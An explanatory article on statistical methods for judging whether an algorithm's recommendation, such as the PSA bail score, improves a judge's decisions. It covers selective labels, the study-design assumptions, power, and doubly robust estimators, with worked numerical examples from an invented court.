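# Learning when a human decision maker should follow or override an AI recommendation, with doubly robust estimates

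## What is being decided and how a decision is scored

At a bail hearing in an American court, a judge sets the terms on which an arrested person can go home to wait for trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which requires no money up front, and cash bail, which requires the person to deposit a set sum with the court before release. An algorithm may recommend one or the other. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail, which the judge is free to ignore.

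People make many other decisions with the help of an algorithm's recommendation. A doctor may use software that recommends whether to prescribe a drug, and a loan officer may use a credit model. In each setting, we can ask whether the recommendations improve decisions, and for which cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, developed statistical methods for answering these questions from data and tried them on a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County. Their methods need very few assumptions, but they require a precise definition of a good decision.

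### Three systems and two rules

In each case, such as a bail hearing, A is the AI recommendation and D is the human's decision. For both, 1 means the intervention (such as cash bail or treatment) and 0 means no intervention. Z is 1 if the decision maker saw the recommendation and 0 if not.

Ben-Michael and colleagues compare three ways of deciding. In the human-alone system, the judge decides without seeing the AI recommendation. In the human-with-AI system, the judge sees the recommendation and then decides. In the AI-alone system, the court carries out the recommendation. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on the paper, notes that decisions in the two systems with a judge take effect, but nobody can find out how the same judge would have decided the same case under the other condition. The AI-alone system, by contrast, may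 never have decided a real case, but an analyst can compute its recommendation for every case in the file, including those where the judge never saw it.

The result of one of the three comparisons does not determine the results of the other two. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, points out that a risk tool can beat judges when used alone and still fail to improve their decisions when used as advice. Judges may disregard it or rely on it in the wrong cases.

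The answer may also differ from case to case, so a rule can determine it from each case's recorded features. A *provision rule* determines whether to show the judge the recommendation, and a *follow rule* determines whether to carry out the recommendation in place of the judge's own decision. Each rule uses two of the three systems, depending on the case: human-alone and human-with-AI for provision, and human-alone and AI-alone for following.

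An override is a human decision that departs from the AI recommendation, and the two rules treat it differently. A provision rule leaves the judge free to override. If the judge tends to override well in some type of case, that counts in favour of showing the recommendation there, because the rule rests on what the judge does after seeing it. A follow rule removes the possibility: where it applies, the recommendation takes effect and the judge's view has no bearing. Everywhere else the judge decides alone, and the decision may or may not match the recommendation. So a follow rule never instructs anyone to do the opposite of what the AI recommends. At most it leaves the matter to the judge. (The literature also uses "override" for the reverse event, an AI recommendation displacing a human decision. Here the word always means the human departing from the AI.)

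### What would have happened

For each case, D(0) is the decision the judge would make without the recommendation, and D(1) is the decision the judge would make after seeing it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Each hearing happens only once, so the data include only one of the two decisions, D(0) if Z = 0 and D(1) if Z = 1.

The outcome the judge is trying to predict also has potential versions. Let Y = 1 if something bad happens, such as an arrest for a new crime, and Y = 0 if it doesn't. Y(0) is the outcome with no intervention, and Y(1) is the outcome with one. The 0 in Y(0) means "no intervention", whereas the 0 in D(0) means "no recommendation shown".

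Ben-Michael and colleagues score every decision against Y(0), the *baseline outcome*. For bail, the decision is the choice between a signature bond and cash bail, and Y(0) is what the arrested person would do on a signature bond. This can differ from what they would do if free, because the type of bond doesn't fully determine who is released. Some people with cash bail pay it and leave jail, and some with signature bonds stay in jail because immigration officers or another authority have asked for a hold. The judge can also attach conditions such as drug testing or a stay-away order, but the preprint of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) leaves these out of the analysis.

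*Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, acknowledges a drawback of scoring decisions by the baseline outcome, Y(0), alone. It describes an older scheme that uses both potential outcomes to sort people into three groups. A *preventable* case would offend only if released, a *safe* case would not offend either way, and a *risky* case would offend regardless of the decision. Scoring by Y(0) treats preventable and risky cases alike, so cash bail for a risky case counts as a correct decision even though it prevented nothing. Telling the two apart would take stronger assumptions, because nobody observes both outcomes for one person. Y(0) is also a natural yardstick for the PSA, which aims to predict behaviour after release.

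### Errors and their costs

The baseline outcome and the decision can combine in four ways. In the table, D\* is the decision of the system being evaluated. It equals D(0) for the human alone, D(1) for the human with AI, and A for the AI alone.

| | No intervention (D\* = 0) | Intervention (D\* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Good baseline outcome, Y(0) = 0** | True negative, cost 0 | False positive, cost ℓ |
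| **Bad baseline outcome, Y(0) = 1** | False negative, cost 1 | True positive, cost 0 |

A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then commits a crime. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have committed a crime on a signature bond. The *cost ratio* ℓ is the weight given to a false positive when a false negative has weight 1. At ℓ = 1, the two errors are equally bad. At ℓ = 0.2, five false positives are as bad as one false negative, and at ℓ = 2, one false positive is as bad as two false negatives.

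The *risk* of a system is the share of cases that are false negatives plus ℓ times the share that are false positives:

R(ℓ; D\*) = Pr(Y(0) = 1, D\* = 0) + ℓ × Pr(Y(0) = 0, D\* = 1)

A lower risk is better. At ℓ = 1, the risk is the proportion of wrong decisions. Both terms in the risk are shares of *all* cases. Many studies instead report a measure such as the misconduct rate among released defendants, whose denominator changes with the number of people the judge releases.

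No dataset can determine the value of ℓ. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi interpret much of the disagreement between strict and lenient judges as being about which error is worse, and two judges who made identical predictions would still decide differently if they held different values of ℓ. The two errors also tend to harm different people. In D'Amour's lending example, a loan that goes bad hurts the lender, while a wrongly refused loan hurts the applicant.

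The zeros in the table are a simplification. Having to find bail money is a burden even for someone who would have offended, so one could argue that a true positive should have a nonzero cost. The supplement gives a version with a separate cost for each of the four cells.

Judges may also have aims that the table leaves out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the *omitted payoff* problem. A sentencing judge, for example, considers retribution and deterrence as well as the chance of another crime. If a judge sets cash bail for a reason unrelated to Y, the method may count a false positive even though the judge made no prediction error. This is less of a problem for bail than for sentencing where the law limits judges to considering a few risks. The outcome is also a proxy, since arrests depend partly on how many police are present, and many crimes go unreported.

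### Why rearrest rates and bail rates mislead

Simply comparing how many people the police rearrest under each system, or how often the judge sets cash bail, does not show who decides better.

Suppose Judges North and South each see the same 100 people, 30 of whom would commit a new crime if released on a signature bond. North sets cash bail for 30 people, including 20 of the future offenders, so she makes 10 false negatives and 10 false positives. South sets cash bail for 60 people, including 25 of the future offenders, and makes 5 false negatives and 35 false positives. South has fewer crimes after release (5 against 10) and a lower rate among those released, at 12.5% (5 of 40) against North's 14.3% (10 of 70). But South also sets cash bail for 35 people who didn't need it. When false positives and false negatives count equally (ℓ = 1), South's risk is 0.40 and North's is 0.20. If ℓ were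 only 0.1, South would have the lower risk, at 0.085 against North's 0.11.

Judge West sets cash bail for 30 people chosen at random. On average, West catches 9 future offenders and burdens 21 other people, which leaves 21 false negatives and a risk of 0.42 at ℓ = 1. West has the same bail rate as North, who exercises judgement, so we can't use the bail rate to distinguish North's decisions from random ones.

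An ordinary A/B test assigns cases at random to two versions of a system and compares averages. Ben-Michael and colleagues object that this gives an effect on outcomes and an effect on decisions, with no obvious way to combine them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes one alternative, which is to assign a value directly to each final outcome and each decision, without considering what would have happened otherwise.

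That 2025 paper uses bail as its example and assigns a loss to each missed court date or new crime, and a loss to society to each detention. The two approaches are more similar than they look. D'Amour shows that in a randomised comparison the difference in risk is a weighted sum of two observable differences, one in how often bad outcomes follow release and one in how often the judge releases, with weights that come from ℓ. Neither rate is informative on its own.

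### Selective labels

The three judges were easy to score because the example included everyone's baseline outcome, Y(0). In real cases, the court later learns Y(0) if the judge gives someone a signature bond, but never learns it if the judge sets cash bail. The human decisions being evaluated therefore also determine which outcomes the evaluator sees, a difficulty that Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named in *The Selective Labels Problem*.

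Courts do record what happens after cash bail. Slides by Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), also titled *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, list a new crime in 53 of the 238 Dane County cases where the judge set cash bail without seeing the PSA. But those 53 outcomes are values of Y(1), which describe how people behaved with cash bail, so an analyst who used them as baseline outcomes would be estimating a different quantity.

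We can't safely fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same age, charges and record, because the judge knows things that aren't in the data. A police affidavit may describe the arrest in detail, or a defence lawyer may mention a job and a family nearby. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. If two men look identical on paper and the judge releases only one of them, the judge probably had a reason, and that reason may bear on what the other man would have done. The exact results in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) require that outcomes be missing at random among people with the same recorded features. Where the judge acts on unrecorded information, the paper gives only a range.

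### An invented court

To check the formulas with numbers, suppose a court hears 2,000 cases and shows the judge the AI recommendation in 1,000 of them, chosen at random. In each half, the algorithm recommends release (A = 0) in 700 cases and cash bail (A = 1) in 300.

| Judge sees the recommendation? | Recommendation (A) | Decision (D) | Cases | Bad baseline outcome, Y(0) = 1 | Good baseline outcome, Y(0) = 0 |
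|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (Z = 0) | 0 | 0 | 600 | 90 | 510 |
| No (Z = 0) | 0 | 1 | 100 | hidden | hidden |
| No (Z = 0) | 1 | 0 | 180 | 63 | 117 |
| No (Z = 0) | 1 | 1 | 120 | hidden | hidden |
| Yes (Z = 1) | 0 | 0 | 650 | 110 | 540 |
| Yes (Z = 1) | 0 | 1 | 50 | hidden | hidden |
| Yes (Z = 1) | 1 | 0 | 160 | 53 | 107 |
| Yes (Z = 1) | 1 | 1 | 140 | hidden | hidden |

The baseline outcome is missing from every row with D = 1, whatever the algorithm recommended. Among the cases where the judge saw no recommendation, the 90 and the 63 are false negatives of the human-alone system, and the 510 and the 117 are true negatives. The 100 and the 120 contain all of its false positives, mixed with true positives in an unknown proportion.

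The same rows are classified differently when the AI decides alone. In 180 cases, the algorithm recommended cash bail and the judge, who had not seen the recommendation, chose release. The file includes these people's baseline outcomes, which show that the AI would have been right about 63 of them and wrong about 117. In another 100 cases, the algorithm recommended release but the judge set cash bail, so the file has no record of what those people would have done if released.

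## Checking that the study can support the comparison

In the invented court, cases are randomly split into two halves, and the judge sees the algorithm's recommendation in only one. Because the split is random, the algorithm recommends cash bail equally often in both halves. Random assignment also tends to balance things that no file records, such as how alarming the police affidavits are. Without random assignment, a difference between the halves might be unrelated to the quality of the judge's decisions.

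Ben-Michael and colleagues state three assumptions that make the comparison valid, and their notation implies a fourth. In the table, X is a case's recorded features, Y(z, d) is the outcome under provision z and decision d, and e(x) is the *propensity*, the probability that the judge sees the recommendation in a case with features x.

| Assumption | Formal statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfounded provision | Given X, Z is independent of A, D(0), D(1), Y(0) and Y(1) | Among cases with the same recorded features, showing the recommendation is unrelated to what the AI advises, what the judge would decide or how the person would behave |
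| Overlap | η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η for some η > 0 | In every type of case, the judge sometimes sees the recommendation and sometimes doesn't |
| Single-blinding | Y(0, d) = Y(1, d) for each decision d | Showing the recommendation affects the outcome only through the decision |
| No spillover | The decision in a case depends on Z in that case and in no other | What the judge saw in earlier cases doesn't change this decision |

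### What the judge may know

None of these assumptions limits what the judge can base her decisions on. Suppose she sets cash bail whenever the affidavit mentions a knife, and the researchers never see the affidavits. Because the AI recommendation is provided at random, about as many knife cases fall in one half as in the other, so knives can't explain a difference between the halves. They would bias a comparison of people who got cash bail with people who got signature bonds, but the method doesn't make that comparison. The method also doesn't require the judge's decisions to vary within each type of case, so she could release every first-time shoplifter.

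Other methods require more assumptions. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed the same Dane County trial and estimated effects separately for safe, preventable and risky cases. Part of their analysis assumes that the judge's decision is unrelated to the potential outcomes, given the recorded features. They doubted this assumption because the judge had information that they lacked, so they added a sensitivity analysis.

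### Who gets the recommendation

In Dane County, a court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival. If the last digit was even, staff gave the judge a printout with the PSA scores, the recommendation and the supporting criminal history. Imai and colleagues explain that prosecutors couldn't steer a case towards an even number because only the employee knew which numbers were coming next. The rule put 948 cases in the group with the PSA and 943 in the group without it.

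A clerk who thinks the judge needs help with serious cases might slip extra printouts into those files. The shown cases (those where the judge sees the recommendation) would then be more serious than the unshown ones, and the recommendation would seem to cause more cash bail and more crime. An analyst can detect this by comparing the two groups on anything that existed before the hearing, including the recommendation itself. If the algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of the invented court's shown cases and 24% of the unshown ones, the gap would be almost six times its standard error.

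Whether the analyst can correct for the clerk's choices depends on what the clerk looked at. If the clerk looked at the charge, the analyst can compare cases with the same charge and estimate how likely the clerk was to add the printout for each. If the clerk looked at the affidavit, adjusting for recorded features is not guaranteed to work, even if the groups look balanced on all of those features.

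Overlap fails if the clerk adds the printout to every violent case. The data then contain no violent cases without it, so the analysis should drop violent cases and draw no conclusion about them. Propensities close to 0 or 1 also cause problems, because the estimator weights each case by one over the probability of the condition it ended up in. A case shown with the printout despite a propensity of 0.02 counts 50 times.

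In a randomised trial, the design guarantees unconfounded provision and overlap, and the analyst knows the propensity, which was 0.5 throughout in Dane County. Ben-Michael and colleagues also allow blocked and matched-pair designs, which randomise within groups of similar cases.

In an observational study, the researcher has to defend the claim that provision was as good as random given X, and must estimate the propensity from the data. Suppose a county rolls out the algorithm in stages, to Courtroom 1 in January and Courtroom 2 in July. An analyst who puts both courtroom and month into X has no overlap at all, since together they fully determine provision. One of them has to come out, with an argument for why it doesn't matter. Leaving out the courtroom means claiming that the two courtrooms hear similar people and have similar judges, which is doubtful if the keenest judge volunteered to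 go first. Leaving out the month means claiming that nothing else changed during the year. Records from before January can test the claim about courtrooms, at least in part, because neither judge had the algorithm then. (If provision never varied anywhere, the analyst needs different methods.)

Earlier PSA research suggests caution about such claims. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe before-and-after studies of reform packages that included the PSA. Two found that release without money bail rose by 20 and 11 percentage points, with no corresponding change in missed court dates or new crime. Another found that missed court dates fell from 30% to 24% and new crime from 20% to 15%. Other reforms in the packages may have contributed to these changes, so they can't safely be credited to the PSA's recommendations.

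### When the recommendation reaches the arrestee

Ben-Michael and colleagues give the obvious example of a breach of single-blinding, in which the judge tells the arrested person about the recommendation and this changes how the person behaves. Suppose the judge in the invented court makes identical decisions in both halves, releasing 780 people in each, of whom 153 would offend. In the shown half she also warns people about their scores, and 30 of the 153 don't offend as a result. The file lists 153 false negatives in one half and 123 in the other, so the recommendation appears to have improved her decisions even though they were the same in both halves.

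Randomisation doesn't prevent this. The supplement mentions an earlier randomised trial of a simple bail-stage risk tool that was combined with a phone reminder programme. Release without money bail rose from 14% to 60%, with no significant change in missed court dates. A reminder call can get someone to court whatever the judge decided, so the methods described here couldn't separate the tool's effect on decisions from the effect of the calls.

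The recommendation can also affect a defendant's behaviour through release conditions such as monitoring, which the Dane County analysis leaves out. If a high score leads the judge to add monitoring to a signature bond, D stays the same but the defendant may behave differently. An analyst can check whether people with signature bonds get such conditions more often when the judge sees the score. Changes in the *amount* of cash bail don't affect the comparison, because it uses outcomes only from people with signature bonds.

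The outcome data allow one further check. Random provision means that the two halves should contain about equally many people with a bad baseline outcome, for each recommendation. Take the 700 people in each half for whom the algorithm recommended release. In the unshown half, 90 of those released offended, and the 100 with cash bail could add anything from 0 to 100 more, so the total is between 90 and 190. In the shown half it is between 110 and 160. The ranges overlap, so the data pass. The supplement gives this check as a formula. For a given recommendation, let b₁ be the share of all shown cases that have this recommendation and end in release followed by an offence, and let c₁ be the share that have it and end in cash bail. Let b₀ and c₀ be the same shares for unshown cases. The data pass if

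−c₁ ≤ b₁ − b₀ ≤ c₀

and the same must hold when b₁ and b₀ count released people who did not offend. Where the algorithm recommended release, the figures for offenders are −0.05 ≤ 0.02 ≤ 0.10. A clear failure, beyond what sampling error could produce, would mean that provision wasn't random or that the recommendation affected outcomes directly.

Passing the check is weak evidence, because the ranges would separate only if the judge's warnings cut the number of offenders from 110 to fewer than 40. A far smaller effect could distort the results badly. It is better to prevent the breach by telling judges not to mention the score and reading a sample of hearing transcripts to see whether they comply.

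### When the judge learns from earlier cases

Spillover is harder to prevent, because judges learn from the recommendations they see. Suppose a judge would get 25% of cases wrong if she never saw the algorithm's recommendations and 20% wrong if she always saw them, so the true benefit is 5 percentage points. In a trial that shows her the recommendation in half of her cases, she notices that the algorithm gives great weight to missed court dates, and she starts doing the same in the other half. If her error rate in that half drops to 21% and stays at 20% in the cases with recommendations, the estimated benefit is only 1 point. She could instead come to rely on the algorithm and get worse at deciding without it. If her error rate without recommendations rose to 28%, the estimated benefit would be 8 points.

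In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) call this change in unassisted decisions the *skilling effect*. They distinguish it from *habituation*, the difference between someone who is used to the algorithm and someone seeing it for the first time. Habituation is also a problem, because a judge who sees the recommendation in half of her cases may be less used to it than one who sees it in every case. They prove that case-by-case randomisation gives a biased estimate of the effect of full adoption whenever outcomes steadily improve or worsen with the number of earlier cases in which the recommendation was shown. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

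Ben-Michael and colleagues try to make spillover less likely by using only each person's first arrest in the study. The judge's decision then can't be influenced by a PSA she saw at the same person's earlier hearing in the study, but what she learned from other people's PSAs can still affect it.

They also cite a test that Imai and colleagues ran on the 1,891 cases, which the judge heard on 274 dates. The test asks whether decisions depend on how many cases came with the PSA on the *previous* hearing date:

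1. Number the dates in order. Using only cases on even-numbered dates, regress the decision on the case's own provision and on the share of shown cases on the date before. Square the coefficient on that share.
2. Replace the real provision on odd-numbered dates with coin flips, and calculate the squared coefficient again.
3. Repeat the coin flips many times. The p-value is the proportion of repetitions in which the result is at least as large as the real one.

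The p-value was 0.71, so the test found no sign of spillover. But when Imai and colleagues simulated data with spillover, the test's power reached about 0.8 only when showing the PSA in all of the previous date's cases, rather than none, multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by 2.72. They therefore advise caution. The test also can't detect spillover within a day, because the data don't give the order of that day's cases, or a lesson that builds up over months, because it affects every date alike.

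If the judge learns slowly from the recommendations, the analyst may still be able to detect it. She knows the recommendation even in unshown cases, so she can check whether the judge's decisions there agree with it more often as the trial goes on. In the invented court, the judge agrees with the hidden recommendation in 72% of unshown cases. A rise from 68% in the first months to 76% in the last would suggest learning, although a change in the kinds of people the police arrest could produce the same pattern. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Shin, Jiang and Imai, 2025), the manual of the R package aihuman, describes the functions SpilloverCRT, which runs the test based on hearing dates, and SpilloverCRTpower, which simulates the test's power.

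The surest remedy is to randomise judges instead of cases, so that some always see the recommendation and others never do. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), by Raji and Liu, notes that such designs exist in healthcare but are rare in studies of people working with algorithms. Wang and Baiocchi propose a more elaborate version, the *stepped double wedge*, in which some judges always see the recommendation, some never do, some start seeing it partway through and some stop. Comparing judges who have just stopped seeing the recommendation with judges who never saw it estimates the skilling effect.

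Both designs need many judges, and the double wedge needs at least two for every time period. Decisions by the same judge tend to resemble each other, so 2,000 cases from ten judges carry less information than 2,000 independent cases. A court with one or two judges may have to randomise by case and accept some risk of bias.

### How many cases the comparison needs

*Power* is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. For the human-with-AI and human-alone systems, the supplement's formula amounts to

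power ≈ 1 − Φ(k − β√n / σ)

where β is the true difference in risk, n is the number of cases and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The critical value k is 1.96 for the usual 5% test. The estimate of β is an average of one score per case, and σ is the standard deviation of those scores. Solving for n gives the sample size:

n > (σ² / β²) × (k − Φ⁻¹(1 − power))²

The supplement writes V for σ in its power formula and for σ² in its sample size formula, so anyone copying the formulas should check which one they need. Ben-Michael and colleagues take σ from the Dane County data, where the standard error was 0.036. With 1,891 cases, that makes σ about 1.57. Their table includes these values:

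| Cases | Risk difference 0.05 | Risk difference 0.10 | Risk difference 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| 2,000 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

At ℓ = 1, a risk difference of 0.05 means five fewer wrong decisions per 100 cases, which would be a substantial improvement. A study with 2,000 cases would fail to detect it 70% of the time. By the formula, 80% power requires about 1,900 cases for a difference of 0.10, 7,700 for 0.05 and 190,000 for 0.01. These figures change with ℓ because σ does.

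Power is much lower within subgroups. The Dane County data include 400 women, and if σ is the same for them as for everyone, the power to detect a difference of 0.10 among them is about 0.25. For the 154 non-white women it is about 0.12. A finding of "no significant effect" in groups this small is very little evidence about whether the recommendation helps there.

A provision rule depends on these subgroup differences, and a rule learned from noisy estimates of them can appear to help when it doesn't. Suppose an analyst divides 2,000 cases into 20 types of 100 cases each, and the recommendation has no effect on risk in any type. Each type's estimated risk difference has a standard error of about 0.16, so around half of the types will seem to benefit by chance. A rule that shows the recommendation only in those types will appear to cut the overall risk by about 0.06, even though it has no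 effect. With a few thousand cases, the analyst should choose among a small set of simple rules over broad groups, fix that set before looking at the results, and distrust any gain measured on the same cases used to learn the rule.

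## Scoring decisions made with and without the recommendation

The judge's risk depends on her false positives as well as her false negatives. Because of selective labels, an analyst can't tell which of the people given cash bail are false positives. In the invented court, the judge imposed cash bail in 220 of the 1,000 cases where she wasn't shown the recommendation and in 190 of the 1,000 where she was. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that comparing her risk with and without the recommendation requires only the difference between the two numbers of false positives, which an analyst can calculate without knowing either number.

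### The difference in false positives

Everyone with a good baseline outcome either gets a signature bond, which makes them a true negative, or gets cash bail, which makes them a false positive. So for both conditions, z = 0 (unshown) and z = 1 (shown),

Pr(Y(0) = 0) = Pr(Y(0) = 0, D(z) = 0) + Pr(Y(0) = 0, D(z) = 1)

The left side doesn't depend on z, because showing the judge a recommendation doesn't change what a person would do on a signature bond. If the share of true negatives goes up, the share of false positives must therefore go down by the same amount:

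FP(1) − FP(0) = TN(0) − TN(1)

Here FP(z) and TN(z) are the shares of false positives and true negatives under condition z. The invented court has 627 true negatives in the unshown half and 647 in the shown half, so the recommendation cuts the share of false positives by an estimated 0.020. False negatives go from 153 to 163, a rise of 0.010. The difference in risk is

R(ℓ; D(1)) − R(ℓ; D(0)) = 0.010 − 0.020ℓ

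At ℓ = 1 this is −0.010, or one fewer wrong decision per 100 cases.

We can check this by guessing the missing number. If 700 people in each half have a good baseline outcome, the judge makes 73 false positives without the recommendation and 53 with it. If 800 people do, she makes 173 and 153. Her risk without the recommendation is 0.226 under the first guess and 0.326 under the second, so we know little about how good her decisions are. But the recommendation removes 20 false positives under either guess. (The *false positive rate*, which divides by the number of people with good baseline outcomes, falls by 2.9 percentage points under one guess and 2.5 under the other. The data give the direction of that change but not its size.)

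The same argument applies to people with bad baseline outcomes, so true positives fall by as much as false negatives rise. Cash bail fell from 220 people to 190 because the judge released, on balance, 20 more people who didn't offend and 10 more who did.

In the supplement, Ben-Michael and colleagues use both facts to allow a separate cost for every cell of the error table. If a true positive costs ℓ₁₁ and a true negative costs ℓ₀₀, the difference in risk is

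(1 − ℓ₁₁) × (change in false negatives) + (ℓ₀₀ − ℓ) × (change in true negatives)

Suppose we assign a loss of 0.2 to cash bail even when the person would have offended. With ℓ = 1 and ℓ₀₀ = 0, the difference becomes 0.8 × 0.010 − 0.020 = −0.012. The recommendation looks slightly better than before because it reduces the number of true positives, which now add to the loss.

The published paper has a misprint in the sentence just before the theorem, which gives the change in false positives as TN(1) − TN(0) instead of TN(0) − TN(1). In the invented court, this error would turn 20 fewer false positives into 20 more, and a risk difference of −0.010 into +0.030. The theorem has the correct sign, as does the derivation in the preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

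The argument fails without single-blinding. If the judge's warnings stop 30 released people from offending, the data have 30 fewer false negatives and 30 more true negatives, and the formula counts the extra true negatives as 30 fewer false positives. This counts the same 30 people twice, so the estimated risk difference at ℓ = 1 is −0.060, although no decision changed.

### One number per case

The full statement of the result, Theorem 1 in the paper, makes the comparison among cases with the same recorded features X and then averages over all cases:

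R(ℓ; D(1)) − R(ℓ; D(0)) = E[ FN(1, X) − FN(0, X) − ℓ × {TN(1, X) − TN(0, X)} ]

Among cases with features X under condition z, FN(z, X) is the share in which the judge releases someone who offends, and TN(z, X) is the share in which she releases someone who doesn't. The analyst can count both. Ben-Michael and colleagues simplify the calculation by combining the decision and the outcome into a single number, the *compound outcome*:

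W = (1 − D) × {(1 + ℓ)Y − ℓ}

W is 1 if the judge releases someone who offends, −ℓ if she releases someone who doesn't, and 0 if she sets cash bail. True negatives count as −ℓ because each extra one means one fewer false positive. When the judge sets cash bail, the outcome doesn't affect W, so it doesn't matter that the file records Y(1) instead of Y(0) for those people.

The risk difference is the mean of W in shown cases minus its mean in unshown cases, provided that provision is random. At ℓ = 1, the invented court gives

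- shown: (163 − 647) / 1,000 = −0.484
- unshown: (153 − 627) / 1,000 = −0.474

and the difference is −0.010, as before. The means themselves are not risks, which can't be negative. Each one is the risk minus ℓ × Pr(Y(0) = 0), an unknown constant that disappears when we subtract.

If provision isn't equally likely in every type of case, comparing the two means can give the wrong answer. Suppose a clerk shows the judge half of the 1,400 cases where the algorithm recommends release, but 450 of the 600 where it recommends cash bail. The judge behaves as she did before, so the mean of W for each type of case stays the same:

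| Recommendation | Shown cases | Mean of W, shown | Unshown cases | Mean of W, unshown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release (A = 0) | 700 | −0.614 | 700 | −0.600 |
| Cash bail (A = 1) | 450 | −0.180 | 150 | −0.180 |

The overall mean is now −0.444 in shown cases and −0.526 in unshown ones. The difference of +0.082 makes the recommendation look harmful only because the shown group includes more cases where the algorithm recommends cash bail, and W is higher in those cases whether or not the judge sees the recommendation. Comparing shown and unshown cases with the same recommendation, as Theorem 1 does, gives −0.014 for the 70% of cases with a release recommendation and 0 for the other 30%, for an average of −0.010.

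### Two simple estimators

With only two types of case, an analyst can make the comparison separately for each type. Real files have many features, and few cases match on all of them. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2014) describes two common solutions. It studies problems such as choosing which advertisement to show a website visitor, where the log records whether the visitor clicked on the advertisement they saw but not whether they would have clicked on another. Provision has the same structure, because each case has a value of W only under the condition it was in.

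A *model-only* estimator predicts W for every case under both conditions. If m(z, x) is the predicted W for a case with features x under condition z, the estimate is the average of m(1, x) − m(0, x). The estimator fails if the predictions are wrong, because nothing in the calculation corrects them. Dudík and colleagues call this estimator the direct method and point out that a model can fit well where the data are plentiful but badly in the cases that matter for the rule under evaluation.

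A *weighting-only* estimator weights each case by one over the probability of the condition it was in, and makes no predictions. This probability, written e(z, x), is the propensity e(x) for shown cases and 1 − e(x) for unshown ones. In the clerk's court, an unshown case with a cash bail recommendation had a 25% chance of being unshown, so it gets a weight of 4. The 150 such cases represent all 600 with that recommendation. The weighted means are −0.484 and −0.474, and their difference is again −0.010.

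Weighting fails if the propensity is wrong, and it can be imprecise even with the correct propensity. In the original invented court, where the propensity is exactly 0.5, the standard error of the weighting-only estimate is 0.040, compared with 0.034 for a simple difference in means. Weighting would need about 40% more cases to match the precision of the simple difference.

### The doubly robust score

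The doubly robust estimator starts with the prediction and uses weighting to correct it. For each case and each condition z, the score is

φ(z) = m(z, x) + [1(Z = z) / e(z, x)] × (W − m(z, x))

where 1(Z = z) is 1 if the case was in condition z and 0 otherwise. Every case gets two scores, φ(1) and φ(0). The score for the condition the case wasn't in is just the prediction. The score for the condition it was in adds the prediction error, weighted up to stand in for similar cases in the other condition. The estimated risk difference is the average of φ(1) − φ(0) over all cases.

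To see why this protects against mistakes, let m̂ and ê be the analyst's versions of the prediction and the propensity, and let m and e be the true values. Among cases with features x, a proportion e are in condition z, and their average prediction error is m − m̂. The average score is therefore

m̂ + (e / ê) × (m − m̂) = m + (e / ê − 1) × (m − m̂)

The last term is the bias, which is the relative error in the propensity multiplied by the error in the prediction. It is zero if either the propensity or the prediction is correct. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is smaller than either error. For example, a 10% error in the propensity and an error of 0.05 in the prediction produce a bias of 0.005 for that condition.

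The clerk's court example covers all the combinations. Suppose a careless analyst leaves out what the AI recommended. Without it, a model predicts −0.444 for every case if the recommendation is shown and −0.526 if it isn't. The propensity without it is 0.575 for every case, since the recommendation was shown in 1,150 of the 2,000 cases.

| Estimator | Nothing wrong | Model ignores A | Propensity ignores A | Both ignore A |
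|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | −0.010 | +0.082 | −0.010 | +0.082 |
| Weighting only | −0.010 | −0.010 | +0.082 | +0.082 |
| Doubly robust | −0.010 | −0.010 | −0.010 | +0.082 |

The doubly robust estimator still works if one of its two models is wrong, but not if both are. In practice both are often wrong, because a feature missing from the file is missing from both models. Double robustness doesn't help if the clerk chose cases by reading affidavits that the analyst never saw.

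Dudík and colleagues tested the three estimators on nine public classification datasets with 4 to 26 classes. They trained a classifier on half of each dataset and measured its true error rate on the other half. Then, for each item in the second half, they picked a class at random and kept only the information about whether that class was correct. They estimated the classifier's error rate from this partial information and repeated the process 500 times. The model-only estimates had by far the largest bias, because a simple linear model predicted the errors poorly. The other two estimators were unbiased, and the doubly robust one had a lower overall error than weighting alone. Training on the doubly robust loss estimates also produced better classifiers, which matters for learning a provision rule.

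The researchers chose the classes at random, so they knew the propensity exactly, as in a randomised trial. The experiment therefore tests the estimator's protection against a wrong outcome model, but not against a badly estimated propensity. The researchers' formulas also show that none of the three estimators is always the least biased. If the outcome model and the propensity are both wrong, a doubly robust estimate can be further from the truth than an estimate from the model alone.

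### Scoring one case by hand

Suppose the judge saw the recommendation and chose a signature bond, and the person then offended, so Z = 1, D = 0 and Y = 1. Let ℓ = 1 and the propensity be 0.5.

The prediction m(z, x) combines two simpler ones: the probability of cash bail, m_D, and the probability that a released person offends, m_Y. Ben-Michael and colleagues combine them as

m(z, x) = (1 − m_D) × {(1 + ℓ)m_Y − ℓ}

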